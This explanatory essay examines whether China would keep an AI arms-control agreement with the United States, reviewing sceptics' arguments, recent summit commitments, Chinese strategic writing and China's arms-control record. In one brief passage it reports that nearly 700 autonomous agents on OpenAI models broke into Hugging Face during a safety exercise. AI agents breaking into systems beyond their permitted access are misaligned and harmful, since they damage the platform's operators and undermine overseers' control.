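# Can China be relied on in an AI arms-control agreement? The evidence on its strategic culture, its record and its AI spending

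## The argument and the agreements it is about

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2023 their presidents have made each other a few public promises about it. Some of these promises count as arms control, which covers agreed limits on weapons or military activities as well as measures to lower the risk of war, such as an emergency line between capitals. American analysts disagree about whether the United States should also accept limits on its own AI work in return for Chinese ones. Much of the disagreement is about China's reliability. Sceptics doubt that a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government, would keep an agreement it had signed.

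### The case against signing

Put together from several authors, the sceptics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The party-state controls Chinese AI companies, so none of them would obey a treaty that the party wanted them to break.
2. China's strategic culture, meaning the lasting beliefs of its elite about when and how force and deception work, prizes deception.
3. Chinese official figures are unreliable, so China's own declarations would prove little.
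4. AI is hard to inspect, so outsiders could not establish the truth for themselves.

Conclusion: an agreement would bind only the United States.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that in the United States and allied countries the law backs a treaty once the government has joined it, whereas in China party members would make sure that nobody obeyed the rules. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat", but they cite no Chinese document or decision that shows this intention. Instead, they draw analogies with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The only support they offer from China's own conduct is a complaint that it has taken the benefits of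 trade agreements while blocking their enforcement.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire draws on Chinese attitudes toward arms control. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. He reports that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for hastening the Soviet decline. These views are evidence of suspicion, which better explains why China might refuse to sign an agreement than why it would sign one and then cheat. McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, though he doesn't name an agreement it has broken.

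Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that China's figures are unreliable. He says the Chinese Communist Party has lied about the country's arsenal, carbon emissions and key economic statistics. He doubts that American intelligence would make up for this, because China broke up much of the American spy network there about fifteen years ago.

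The sceptics largely agree about inspection. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the Washington think tank published a week before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, contrasts AI models with warships, whose tonnage navies could count. A count of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that keeps the rules looks the same as one that breaks them. Dodge and Hochberg's article adds that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They disclose in their opening footnote that Claude 4.7, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the middle section of the article, including that passage, using ideas from one author's conversation with it. They wrote the accusation of intended cheating themselves, but the main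 argument about inspection is in Claude's section. Claude's authorship does not make the argument worse, but the argument should not count as expert testimony on verification, the means by which one party checks whether another complies.

Three of the four premises are about China and one is about the technology. The conclusion needs both kinds, because a deceptive government would run a serious risk of exposure if outsiders could see what they needed to see, and the difficulty of inspection would matter much less if China had its own reasons to comply. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the United States would keep its side of the agreement, which Dodge and Hochberg support with the claim that American institutions ruled out any cheating during the Cold War.

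### Three policies from one suspicion

The sceptics all distrust China but recommend different policies. Dodge and Hochberg want no agreement. They want the United States to deny China and its partners advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and skilled people, and to press allies to do the same. The R Street Institute favours continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but nothing enforceable. McGuire wants a dialogue limited to safety that doesn't negotiate over export controls, and wants those controls made much tighter.

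McGuire's position is the most conditional. He estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by eight months, and thought stricter controls could widen this capability gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, Chinese leaders would then have a motive to seek limits on American AI, and they would keep their side of an agreement for fear that superior American models would expose any violations. So when he calls any agreement "impossible to verify", he is describing present conditions, which he expects a larger American lead to change. After the presidents' September summit, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He also thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

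Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about what China would sign, though both sides start from the premise that China is behind. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China badly wants AI arms control, because a slower race would help the side that is behind. McGuire believes that China is very unlikely to accept real limits, because it still hopes to catch up. What China has proposed and refused in negotiations is better evidence of what it would sign than either deduction.

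Their historical examples also support more than one conclusion. R Street Institute cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan renounced in 1934, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme. Only the Soviet case involved hidden cheating. Japan left openly, and other navies could measure the ships its treaty limited. In the Versailles example, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other powers knew of Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. Better inspection would have helped against the Soviet programme but done little about Germany or Japan. Anyone who proposes an AI agreement therefore has to explain both how the United States would detect Chinese cheating and how it would respond.

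### The case for agreements

Those who favour agreements begin with dangers that neither government can guard against alone. McGuire concedes that a terrorist group that built a biological weapon with an AI model's help could threaten both countries, and that dealing with this risk will take cooperation in the long run. Accidents are another danger. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. Had the agents broken into a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had to decide quickly whether it was a malfunction or an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, conclude that the two governments need a habit of talking before such an incident occurs. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate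 to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours agreements.

The reply to doubts about China's reliability is that an agreement can work without good faith, as long as Chinese leaders judge that keeping the terms serves them better than getting caught breaking them. States that detested each other have met that condition before, and China has kept many of its international commitments. The party could use its control over companies to stop them cheating as well as to make them cheat. Some of the best-known doubts about Chinese AI spending are that the government exaggerates it, which is different from hiding a secret programme. Refusing to sign would leave Chinese developers to carry on without an agreed limit, and the United States would gain no right to inspect their work.

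Each of these replies, like the sceptics' premises, depends on factual assumptions that could turn out to be wrong. None of the replies resolves the hardest objection, which is that some violations might go undetected until the violator had already benefited from them.

### What kind of promise, and how much reliability

A binding treaty creates obligations in international law, while a political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates none. The distinction matters for the sceptics' conclusion because Dodge and Hochberg's argument that a treaty would bind one side more than the other depends on domestic enforcement. No American court will enforce a promise in a summit fact sheet against a company. A political commitment can still constrain one side more through public opinion or official habit, but not through domestic legal enforcement. Either side can also let it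 lapse. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the dialogue the two governments opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires, whatever the motive. Trust is the expectation that the other side will comply even when nobody is checking. A government can comply out of fear, self-interest or inertia, and its partner can count on that without trusting it. So whether China can be trusted is a narrower question than whether it would comply, and its compliance would depend on what the agreement requires.

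A little arithmetic makes this exact. Let B be what the United States gains if an agreement holds and L what it loses if China cheats, each measured against having no agreement. If p is the probability that China complies, signing pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (B + L).

If the loss from cheating is a quarter of the gain from compliance, an agreement breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of compliance. If the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even chance is 90 per cent. Verification helps because fear of exposure raises p and early discovery lowers L. The figures here are illustrative, but they show why a single judgement about China's character cannot settle every proposal.

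An incident hotline requires little trust. Each side promises to warn the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across the border, and if China stays silent, the United States is roughly where it would be without the hotline. But the hotline still requires some honesty. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and a government could use the hotline to pass off an attack as an accident. A hotline also needs reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other.

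Rules on military use are more demanding. A promise to keep a human in certain decisions concerns software and command procedures that foreigners seldom see, and the temptation to break it varies with the decision. The temptation is small for nuclear launch, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only case where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. But speed matters a great deal in conventional war, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

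A cap on training is the agreement that would depend most on China's reliability. It would limit how much compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips) a developer may use to train a new model, and so would directly restrict frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. If American companies stopped at the limit and a Chinese laboratory secretly exceeded it, the laboratory could close an eight-month gap while the agreement was still in force. The sceptics' argument fits this agreement best, and the central technical dispute is whether anyone could verify compliance. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a cap. After the September summit, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

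### What the two governments have promised so far

- November 2023, San Francisco: Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai.
- May 2024, Geneva: officials held the first round of that dialogue.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a White House statement that Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes. The official Chinese summary echoed it.
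- May 2026, Beijing: Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue between governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
- September 2026, Washington: the two presidents established that dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump also announced future "joint guardrails".

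All six are political commitments or steps towards carrying one out, and none is a binding treaty. The public record supports some of them much better than others.

The September promises are well documented, because both governments published them. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which match almost clause for clause. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "AI" and "in" November. But the promises have little substance. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices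 for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. His expectation does not oblige either government to do anything.

The terms of the Shenzhen understanding are much harder to establish. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military operations. The declaration that Xi, Trump and President Putin of Russia issued the same day, which Global Times printed as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads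 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of which concerns AI. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The public evidence for the rule is therefore one American official's summary of a conversation. If the United States later accused China of breaking it, there would be no agreed text to judge China's conduct against.

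Trump's guardrails are vaguer still. He announced them on 20 November without describing their content or giving a timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The next obvious occasion to put something in writing is the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but the Chinese government had not confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) notes that after Shenzhen, Trump told reporters China would have some representation at the summit but did not say who would come.

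## Chinese writing on deception and on arms control

Modern Chinese strategists have written a good deal about arms control, and their work bears more directly on how China would treat an agreement than *The Art of War* does. The premise that China's strategic culture prizes deception often starts from a sentence in that book, "All warfare is based on deception" (Lionel Giles's 1910 translation). The treatise is about 2,500 years old, and tradition attributes it to Sunzi (Sun Tzu in the older spelling). Chinese officers still study it, so the sentence deserves attention, but it is about warfare, and governments mostly sign arms-control agreements in peacetime.

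### Deception in the military classics

Sunzi's examples of deception are all things a general does to an opposing army. A general should seem unable to attack when he is able, appear far away when he is near, hold out bait, feign disorder, provoke a hot-tempered opponent and strike where nobody expects him. A few lines before these examples, Sunzi lists sincerity among the commander's virtues, along with wisdom, benevolence, courage and strictness. He evidently didn't recommend lying as a habit.

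Sun Tzu writes little about agreements between states. He warns in his chapter on armies on the march that "peace proposals unaccompanied by a sworn covenant indicate a plot". He assumes that enemies use diplomacy to deceive, but he also treats a sworn covenant as a sign that an offer is serious. A Chinese officer could read the line as permission to make false proposals, but could just as easily read it as a reason to distrust American ones.

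*Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026) describes how Sunzi ranks the ways of winning. The best is to defeat the enemy's plans by outwitting him. Next comes diplomacy, which can separate him from his allies, then open battle, and last the siege of cities. Sunzi therefore treats diplomacy as a tool of conflict. Stevens disagrees with Western readers who see subduing the enemy without fighting as the essence of Sunzi's book. He argues that most of it concerns preparation and clever tactics in actual fighting. He adds that China's Academy of Military Sciences has counted 3,790 wars in Chinese history.

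*The Art of War* is one of the Seven Military Classics, a collection that dates from the eleventh century. Another of the seven, the *Six Secret Teachings*, has a chapter on ruining a rival state without a battle. *Civil Offensive*, a summary of that chapter on a popular website about persuasion, lists methods such as bribing the rival's assistants, allying secretly with his best people, and delaying and distracting his visiting officials while treating them well. The website is a weak source, but the chapter is evidence against the claim that the classics confine deception to the battlefield. However, its advice assumes that the ruler means to destroy his enemy, and doesn't deal with two states that both want a bargain to hold.

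It is uncertain how much any of this guides China's present leaders. Stevens reports that Xi Jinping has displayed the *Six Secret Teachings* on a bookshelf and echoed Sunzi's opening line about the importance of war to the state. Stevens also cites renewed interest in the classics in the journal *China Military Science*. But a leader can quote Sunzi in a speech about a policy he chose for other reasons. Stevens accepts a reservation raised by Andrew Scobell, an American specialist on the Chinese military, that establishing a classical text's influence on a decision requires evidence that leaders drew on it when they decided. Stevens thinks such evidence cannot be obtained under Xi.

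### Johnston's study of the classics and the Ming

In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston systematically tested whether the seven classics contain one consistent set of strategic preferences, and whether Chinese officials shared those preferences when they faced a real enemy.

Johnston began with assumptions that any strategic tradition has to make about whether war is normal or an aberration, whether every gain for the adversary is a loss for oneself, and how well force works. These assumptions imply an order of preference among strategies. People who think that war is avoidable and adversaries can be persuaded should prefer accommodation first, then defence, then attack, while people who think that conflict is constant and adversaries are implacable should prefer the reverse order. Johnston coded the seven texts for their claims about violence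 and its results, and for the terms used to justify action against an adversary. He also checked whether the texts agreed with one another, since without agreement there would be no single tradition to test.

Johnston then compared the preferences he had found in the classics with policy advice under the Ming dynasty, which ruled from 1368 to 1644 and faced the Mongols on its northern border. He examined a series of memorials (written submissions to the emperor) in which officials argued about the Mongols and recommended what to do.

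He found two traditions. The Confucian tradition holds that good government and virtue win over adversaries and that force is a last resort. The other, which he called "parabellum" after the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, treats conflict as more or less zero-sum and violence as effective, and favours offensive and even pre-emptive force. In his account, the parabellum tradition guided what officials recommended, and they used Confucian language to make their recommendations respectable. The Strategy Bridge's *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China* likewise describes the idealised tradition as a way to justify decisions in culturally acceptable terms, which masked what Chinese statesmen thought would make them secure.

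An idea called *quan bian*, or absolute flexibility, limits the preference for attack. Circumstances keep changing, so the strategist has to be free to use whatever means suit them. A ruler attacks if he is strong enough, and otherwise defends himself or conciliates the enemy until the balance improves.

For an AI agreement, the finding about flexibility is more troubling than anything in the classics about deceit. A government that thought this way might accept limits while it was behind and look for a way out once it had caught up. Johnston's material doesn't show whether it would violate the agreement secretly or withdraw openly, as Japan did from the Washington Naval Treaty. He also didn't think the pattern was unique to China, and concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between nations than believers in the concept suppose. In a later talk for NSI, an American research company,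 he cited the belief that the Chinese are skilled at deception and long-term thinking as an example of a common American stereotype.

One dynasty and one frontier are a narrow basis for claims about Chinese strategy in general, and almost four centuries have passed since the Ming fell. A state with no special strategic culture might also attack when strong and conciliate when weak. Johnston answers that elites learn this realpolitik from their texts and traditions, and that the international balance of power doesn't simply force it on them. He may be right, but if elites in many countries have learned much the same lesson, that lesson is no reason to trust China's signature less than another great power's.

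### The deception thesis and its critics

The best-known version of the stronger thesis is *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) by Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official. He argues that Chinese hawks have pursued a plan to overtake the United States by 2049, a century after the Communist victory, and have hidden it by appearing weak and friendly so that Americans would help. He says they learned this method from the Warring States period, the centuries of conflict before China's unification in 221 BC. If he is right, the default assumption should be that Chinese cooperation is a ruse.

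Much of Pillsbury's evidence consists of conversations, defectors' accounts and Chinese-language writing that few of his readers can check. Jude Blanchette, an American specialist on Chinese politics, checked some of the citations and argued in *The Devil Is in the Footnotes* (2018) that Pillsbury had quoted selectively and read more into several sources than they contain. The thesis is also hard to test, because both hostile and friendly conduct are consistent with a secret plan.

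Mahnken's *Secrecy and Stratagem* (2011), a paper for Australia's Lowy Institute, makes a more careful case. One of the eight tenets he attributes to Chinese strategic culture is that secrecy and stratagem can bring a decisive victory over a superior adversary. He cites Sunzi, Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide China's capacities and bide its time, and *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military handbook that lists stratagem among the main characteristics of military science. He also cites the defection of two Nationalist divisions, induced by the Communists, at the battle of Huai Hai in 1948. That example is a poor fit, since persuading enemy soldiers to change sides needn't involve deceit. Deng's advice is closer to the fear of a hidden AI programme, but keeping quiet about one's strength is different from breaking a signed promise.

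Mahnken acknowledges that faith in deception is not uniquely Chinese, citing Persia as another case, and that culture influences decisions without determining them. He proposes three checks on whether the belief in stratagem operates in practice: a systematic study of Chinese doctrine, a search for deception in military exercises, and a search for concealment in weapons programmes such as the anti-ship ballistic missile. Even if all three came out as he expects, they would show that the Chinese military practises deception, but judging whether China keeps agreements requires examining its record on agreements.

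He reports one explanation that also makes culture less important. Jason Bruzdzinski has argued that Chinese strategists took an interest in trickery because their weapons were inferior and they needed to compensate. Bruzdzinski regards this interest as part of the strategic culture, but if it grew out of military weakness, it could fade as China's weapons improve.

Other armed forces also deceive their enemies. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to convince German commanders that the invasion of France would come at Calais, and the American military has a published joint doctrine on deception. The classic texts do differ in emphasis, since Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whom Western officers study, stressed decisive battle where Sunzi stressed outwitting the enemy. But few people would conclude from the Calais deception that Britain and the United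 States cannot keep a treaty.

Scholars also disagree about whether culture can explain conduct at all. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, held that culture pervades behaviour so thoroughly that nobody can separate the two. Johnston objected that if culture includes behaviour it cannot also explain behaviour, since every act then becomes evidence of the culture that supposedly caused it. Stevens sides with Gray, and finds that Communist China has preferred to open its wars with a surprise attack in overwhelming force, then withdraw once the enemy has learned a lesson. Gray's approach may help historians understand a war afterwards, but it is of little use for predicting whether China would keep an agreement, because keeping it and breaking it would both count under his approach as expressions of Chinese culture.

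In *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007), Feng Huiyun studied the beliefs of individual leaders using operational code analysis, which infers from leaders' statements whether they see politics as harmonious or conflictual and which means they think work best. She concluded that their outlook was largely defensive and owed more to Confucian ideas than Johnston had allowed. But the method relies on public statements, so if Johnston is right that Chinese leaders use Confucian language for show, her results may reflect that language rather than what the leaders believe.

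Scobell, whom Mahnken quotes, combines the two pictures. He thinks Chinese leaders are disposed to take offensive military action while rationalising it as purely defensive. That would cause trouble in an agreement even if nobody set out to cheat, because a government convinced that all its military work is defensive could exceed a vaguely worded limit and sincerely deny it.

### Arms control as a "struggle"

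The modern writing on arms control is easier to interpret. Hiim and Trøan report in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (2021) that the word "struggle", which McGuire quotes, appears in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The word is less ominous in Chinese political language than in English, since the party also speaks of its struggle against corruption. Hiim and Trøan also report that Chinese strategists of the time recognised that arms control between the United States and Russia could serve China's interests by lowering the risk of nuclear war and holding down military spending, but worried that its success would bring pressure on China to join.

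Norwegian researchers Hiim and Trøan studied a decade of Chinese assessments and found that suspicion had deepened. Many Chinese analysts saw American proposals for nuclear talks as a trap meant to lock in American superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. They dismissed President Obama's hopes for disarmament as "hollow talk". When the first Trump administration demanded that China join talks with Russia, many saw an attempt to blame China for the collapse of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a similar account in The Japan Times (2020), saying that China viewed the demand as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

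American withdrawals from treaties have fed the distrust. Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that the United States keeps treaties that serve its interests and abandons the rest. Dodge and Hochberg say nearly the same about China. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026), sees a contradiction in the Cold War order because the two superpowers sought stability while competing for nuclear dominance.

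Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the fullest account of where this attitude comes from in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). Wu begins with the American nuclear threats of the Korean War, after which Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to draw China into a partial ban on nuclear tests, before it had tested a weapon. Chinese officials came to believe that the superpowers would finish their own testing and then write rules to stop everyone else. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu judges that the treaty locked China's warhead programme at a low technical level.

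China signed an agreement that one of its leading arms-control scholars thinks left it permanently behind. People who see arms control as a contest can still decide that a particular agreement is worth having.

### Capability first, and secrecy

Wu concludes from this history that China has a traditional order of priorities, which he describes in more detail in a journal article, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025). In his account, China's first aim is to protect the modernisation of its own forces. It builds the ability to retaliate before it reassures anyone else, and protects that work in the meantime with a high level of secrecy.

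Secrecy helps protect a small arsenal. An attacker that knows how many missiles there are and where they are can plan to destroy nearly all of them in a first strike, but one that is unsure has to allow for survivors. The Cold War superpowers had less to fear from disclosure because each had thousands of warheads. Wu explains that their greatest worry was, in Thomas Schelling's phrase, "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side might strike because it believed the other was about to. Hotlines and advance notice of missile launches eased that fear, but a weaker power could see the same openness as helping an enemy target its weapons.

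Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, describes a related difference in what each government wants to know about the other. American officials ask for numbers, locations and technical details, while Chinese officials put more weight on intentions, and therefore on declarations such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In discussions Gallagher reports, a group of American and Chinese experts traced the Chinese emphasis to a belief that obligations follow more from the general character of a relationship than from the clauses of a contract. American sceptics can fairly reply that a declaration of intent is the easiest assurance for a dishonest government to give.

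Gallagher also reports that Chinese security experts agree that verification is an "integral part" of an arms-control treaty, which the sceptics' account leaves out. In the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, China did not question the need for both an international network of sensors and on-site inspections. It quarrelled over the details mostly because it worried that a few countries, above all the United States, had powerful intelligence services of their own, while China would have to depend on the shared system. Chinese officials have been more resistant to disclosing information without a binding agreement that also obliges the other side. If they take the same attitude to AI, they would think that an American plan that starts with voluntary openness and leaves binding terms for later has the order wrong.

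The case for secrecy should weaken as the arsenal grows. Wu puts the Chinese stockpile at around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and cites satellite images of 320 new missile silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* treats his work as a crucial tool for understanding China's approach. Wu thinks the larger force should lead China to take risk reduction more seriously. But he warns that Chinese strategists will not see a shared interest in avoiding nuclear risks until they believe their forces could survive a first strike, and that American missile defences and precision weapons prevent that confidence. He doesn't say how many warheads would be enough, so it remains possible that Chinese strategists will never gain that confidence.

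China's nuclear build-up is also a problem for sympathetic accounts of Chinese thinking. Gallagher argued in 2019 that Chinese security experts saw little risk of nuclear attack as long as they were confident that the United States could not neutralise China's ability to retaliate. She thought this helped to explain why China had "not (yet)" begun a major expansion. Within a few years, one was under way. Chinese experts may have lost that confidence, which her account allows for, but the account gave little warning of when restraint would end. Readings that find deceit in the same culture deserve as much caution when they are used as forecasts.

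Not all Chinese scholars defend the tradition. Zhao (2020) argued that arms control could help China manage future threats to its security, and that Chinese participation in some measures would be worth serious effort if it helped preserve American and Russian limits. Wu calls for "nuclear learning", meaning that Chinese strategists should stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to restrain China and recognise a shared interest in preventing nuclear war. He says unofficial meetings with American experts have helped since the 1980s by training Chinese specialists and giving missile force officers some experience of international discussion. The Pentagon stopped supporting one series of these meetings in 2019 because official talks were making no progress.

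A further obstacle is disagreement over whether trust must come before cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often regard trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If both sides hold to these views, neither trust nor cooperation can begin. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, recommends limited cooperation on shared AI risks that would not depend on strategic trust, which suggests that the Chinese preference is not fixed.

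### The November 2025 white paper

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) is the Chinese government's first white paper on the subject in twenty years. It attributes Chinese policy to a "cultural tradition of harmony", to socialism and to a commitment to peaceful development. Its specific positions are more informative than these general explanations. On Johnston's account, the talk of harmony belongs to a tradition that Chinese governments profess but do not act on.

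Most of the positions in China's white paper on arms control match Wu's description. The government says that each country should decide voluntarily how much to disclose about its nuclear forces, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. It presents its no-first-use pledge as the most practical form of transparency and doesn't say how many warheads it has. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner", and says that all nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, concedes that readers who wanted details about the arsenal may be disappointed, but thinks China was never likely to disclose them. Michael Clarke (2025), writing for the Australia-China Relations Institute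 in Sydney, also uses Wu's account of the tradition to interpret the white paper.

The Chinese government says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires and will never take part in an arms race. These promises contain no numbers, so they do little to constrain China. By Wu's figures, the stockpile more than doubled in the decade before publication. Chinese officials can say that the minimum rose because American missile defences improved, and nothing in the text would prove them wrong. An AI agreement with similar wording, such as a promise to train only models that national security requires, would give the United States nothing to check.

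The government is more specific about multilateral treaties. It supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective verification mechanism. These positions weaken the claim that China rejects verification on principle, but they don't show how much inspection it would accept in practice, because a government risks little by supporting a treaty that others are likely to block. Gallagher, who is generally sympathetic, notes that China has long championed forms of arms control that are popular internationally but unacceptable to the United States.

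The white paper also blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for abandoning treaties, expanding its arsenal and stationing missiles in Asia. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, which compares the document with its 1995 and 2005 predecessors, finds no such direct blame in either. The charge is useful propaganda, but Chinese strategists also make it when writing for one another.

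### Breach or reluctance

A sceptic who cites Sunzi as evidence that China would break an AI agreement has to assume that China's present leaders take guidance from the classics, that they apply advice about enemies in war to governments with which they have signed agreements, and that they would act on it even when exposure would harm China. The first assumption is plausible in a loose sense, though nobody can trace particular decisions to the classics. The classics themselves give little support to the second. Whether the third holds depends on the agreement and on what the other side could detect.

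There is also a statistical difficulty. Suppose an observer thinks a government is as likely to cheat as to comply. Suppose too that 95 per cent of governments that cheat have a military literature in praise of deception, and that 90 per cent of governments that comply have one as well. On learning that China has such a literature, the observer should raise the estimated chance of cheating from 50 per cent to

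0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent.

If only 60 per cent of compliant governments had one, the estimate would rise to about 61 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show that the argument works only if Chinese writing on deception is unusual. Mahnken doesn't claim that it is, and Johnston's conclusion suggests that it isn't.

The modern writing is better evidence, and it mostly predicts reluctance to sign. Strategists who believe that arms control preserves the stronger side's lead will advise against a cap while China is behind, and will prefer broad declarations to numerical limits. Their worry also counts slightly against the idea that China signs in order to cheat. A government that expected to ignore a cap without consequences could sign it and take the credit, and its strategists would have little reason to spend years warning that a cap would keep China behind. They may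 instead fear the inspectors, or what American intelligence would learn from them, but that fear also assumes that a treaty would have consequences for China.

A reluctant government that signs under pressure can still end up breaking the agreement. McGuire's plan is to widen the American lead until Chinese leaders want limits. Wu warns that coercion confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon, and notes that the attempt to shame China into talks in 2020 achieved nothing. If pressure did persuade China to sign, it would be accepting the kind of agreement that its strategists have long described as a trap, and would have more reason than usual to look for a way out. McGuire expects superior American models to deter cheating by exposing it, so his plan would need the American lead to last as long as the agreement.

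Concern for its reputation gives China a reason not to cheat. Christopher Ford, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy is mostly realpolitik but unusually sensitive to image and status. Hiim and Trøan likewise report that Chinese strategists have long worried about isolation in disarmament talks because it harms China's image. Public exposure would hurt a government with that concern, particularly in front of countries other than the United States. Ford adds that the same sensitivity can make China more moralistic and less flexible. Chinese officials might therefore take care to avoid getting caught, and be very slow to admit a violation if they were.

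## China's record under nuclear, missile, chemical and biological agreements

China's arms-control commitments range from binding treaties to loosely worded promises about exports, and its conduct has varied among them. McGuire's claim that the record is poor is fair for some of these commitments and unproven for others. The most detailed public assessment is the U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress on whether other countries keep their agreements, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*. The 2025 edition, which covers 2024, was still the latest in February 2026, when American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test.

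Under its fixed definitions, the department writes "violation" when it has determined that a country acted against a binding obligation, and "concern" when it has reason to suspect a country but the facts or the law remain too uncertain for a determination. Excluding headings, its passages on China use "concern" or a variant six times and never use "violation". The department does find violations by Iran, North Korea and Syria, and it refers to Russia's "ongoing violations" of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons.

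This doesn't prove that China complied, because the department puts some findings in classified annexes and covers chemical weapons in a separate report. But the department is hardly lenient. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, accused the first Trump administration of using the 2020 edition to justify leaving treaties. If American officials had a motive to overstate Chinese cheating, their reluctance to write "violation" is some evidence in China's favor.

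The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, covers nuclear and missile exports in more detail. The table shows the date China accepted each commitment.

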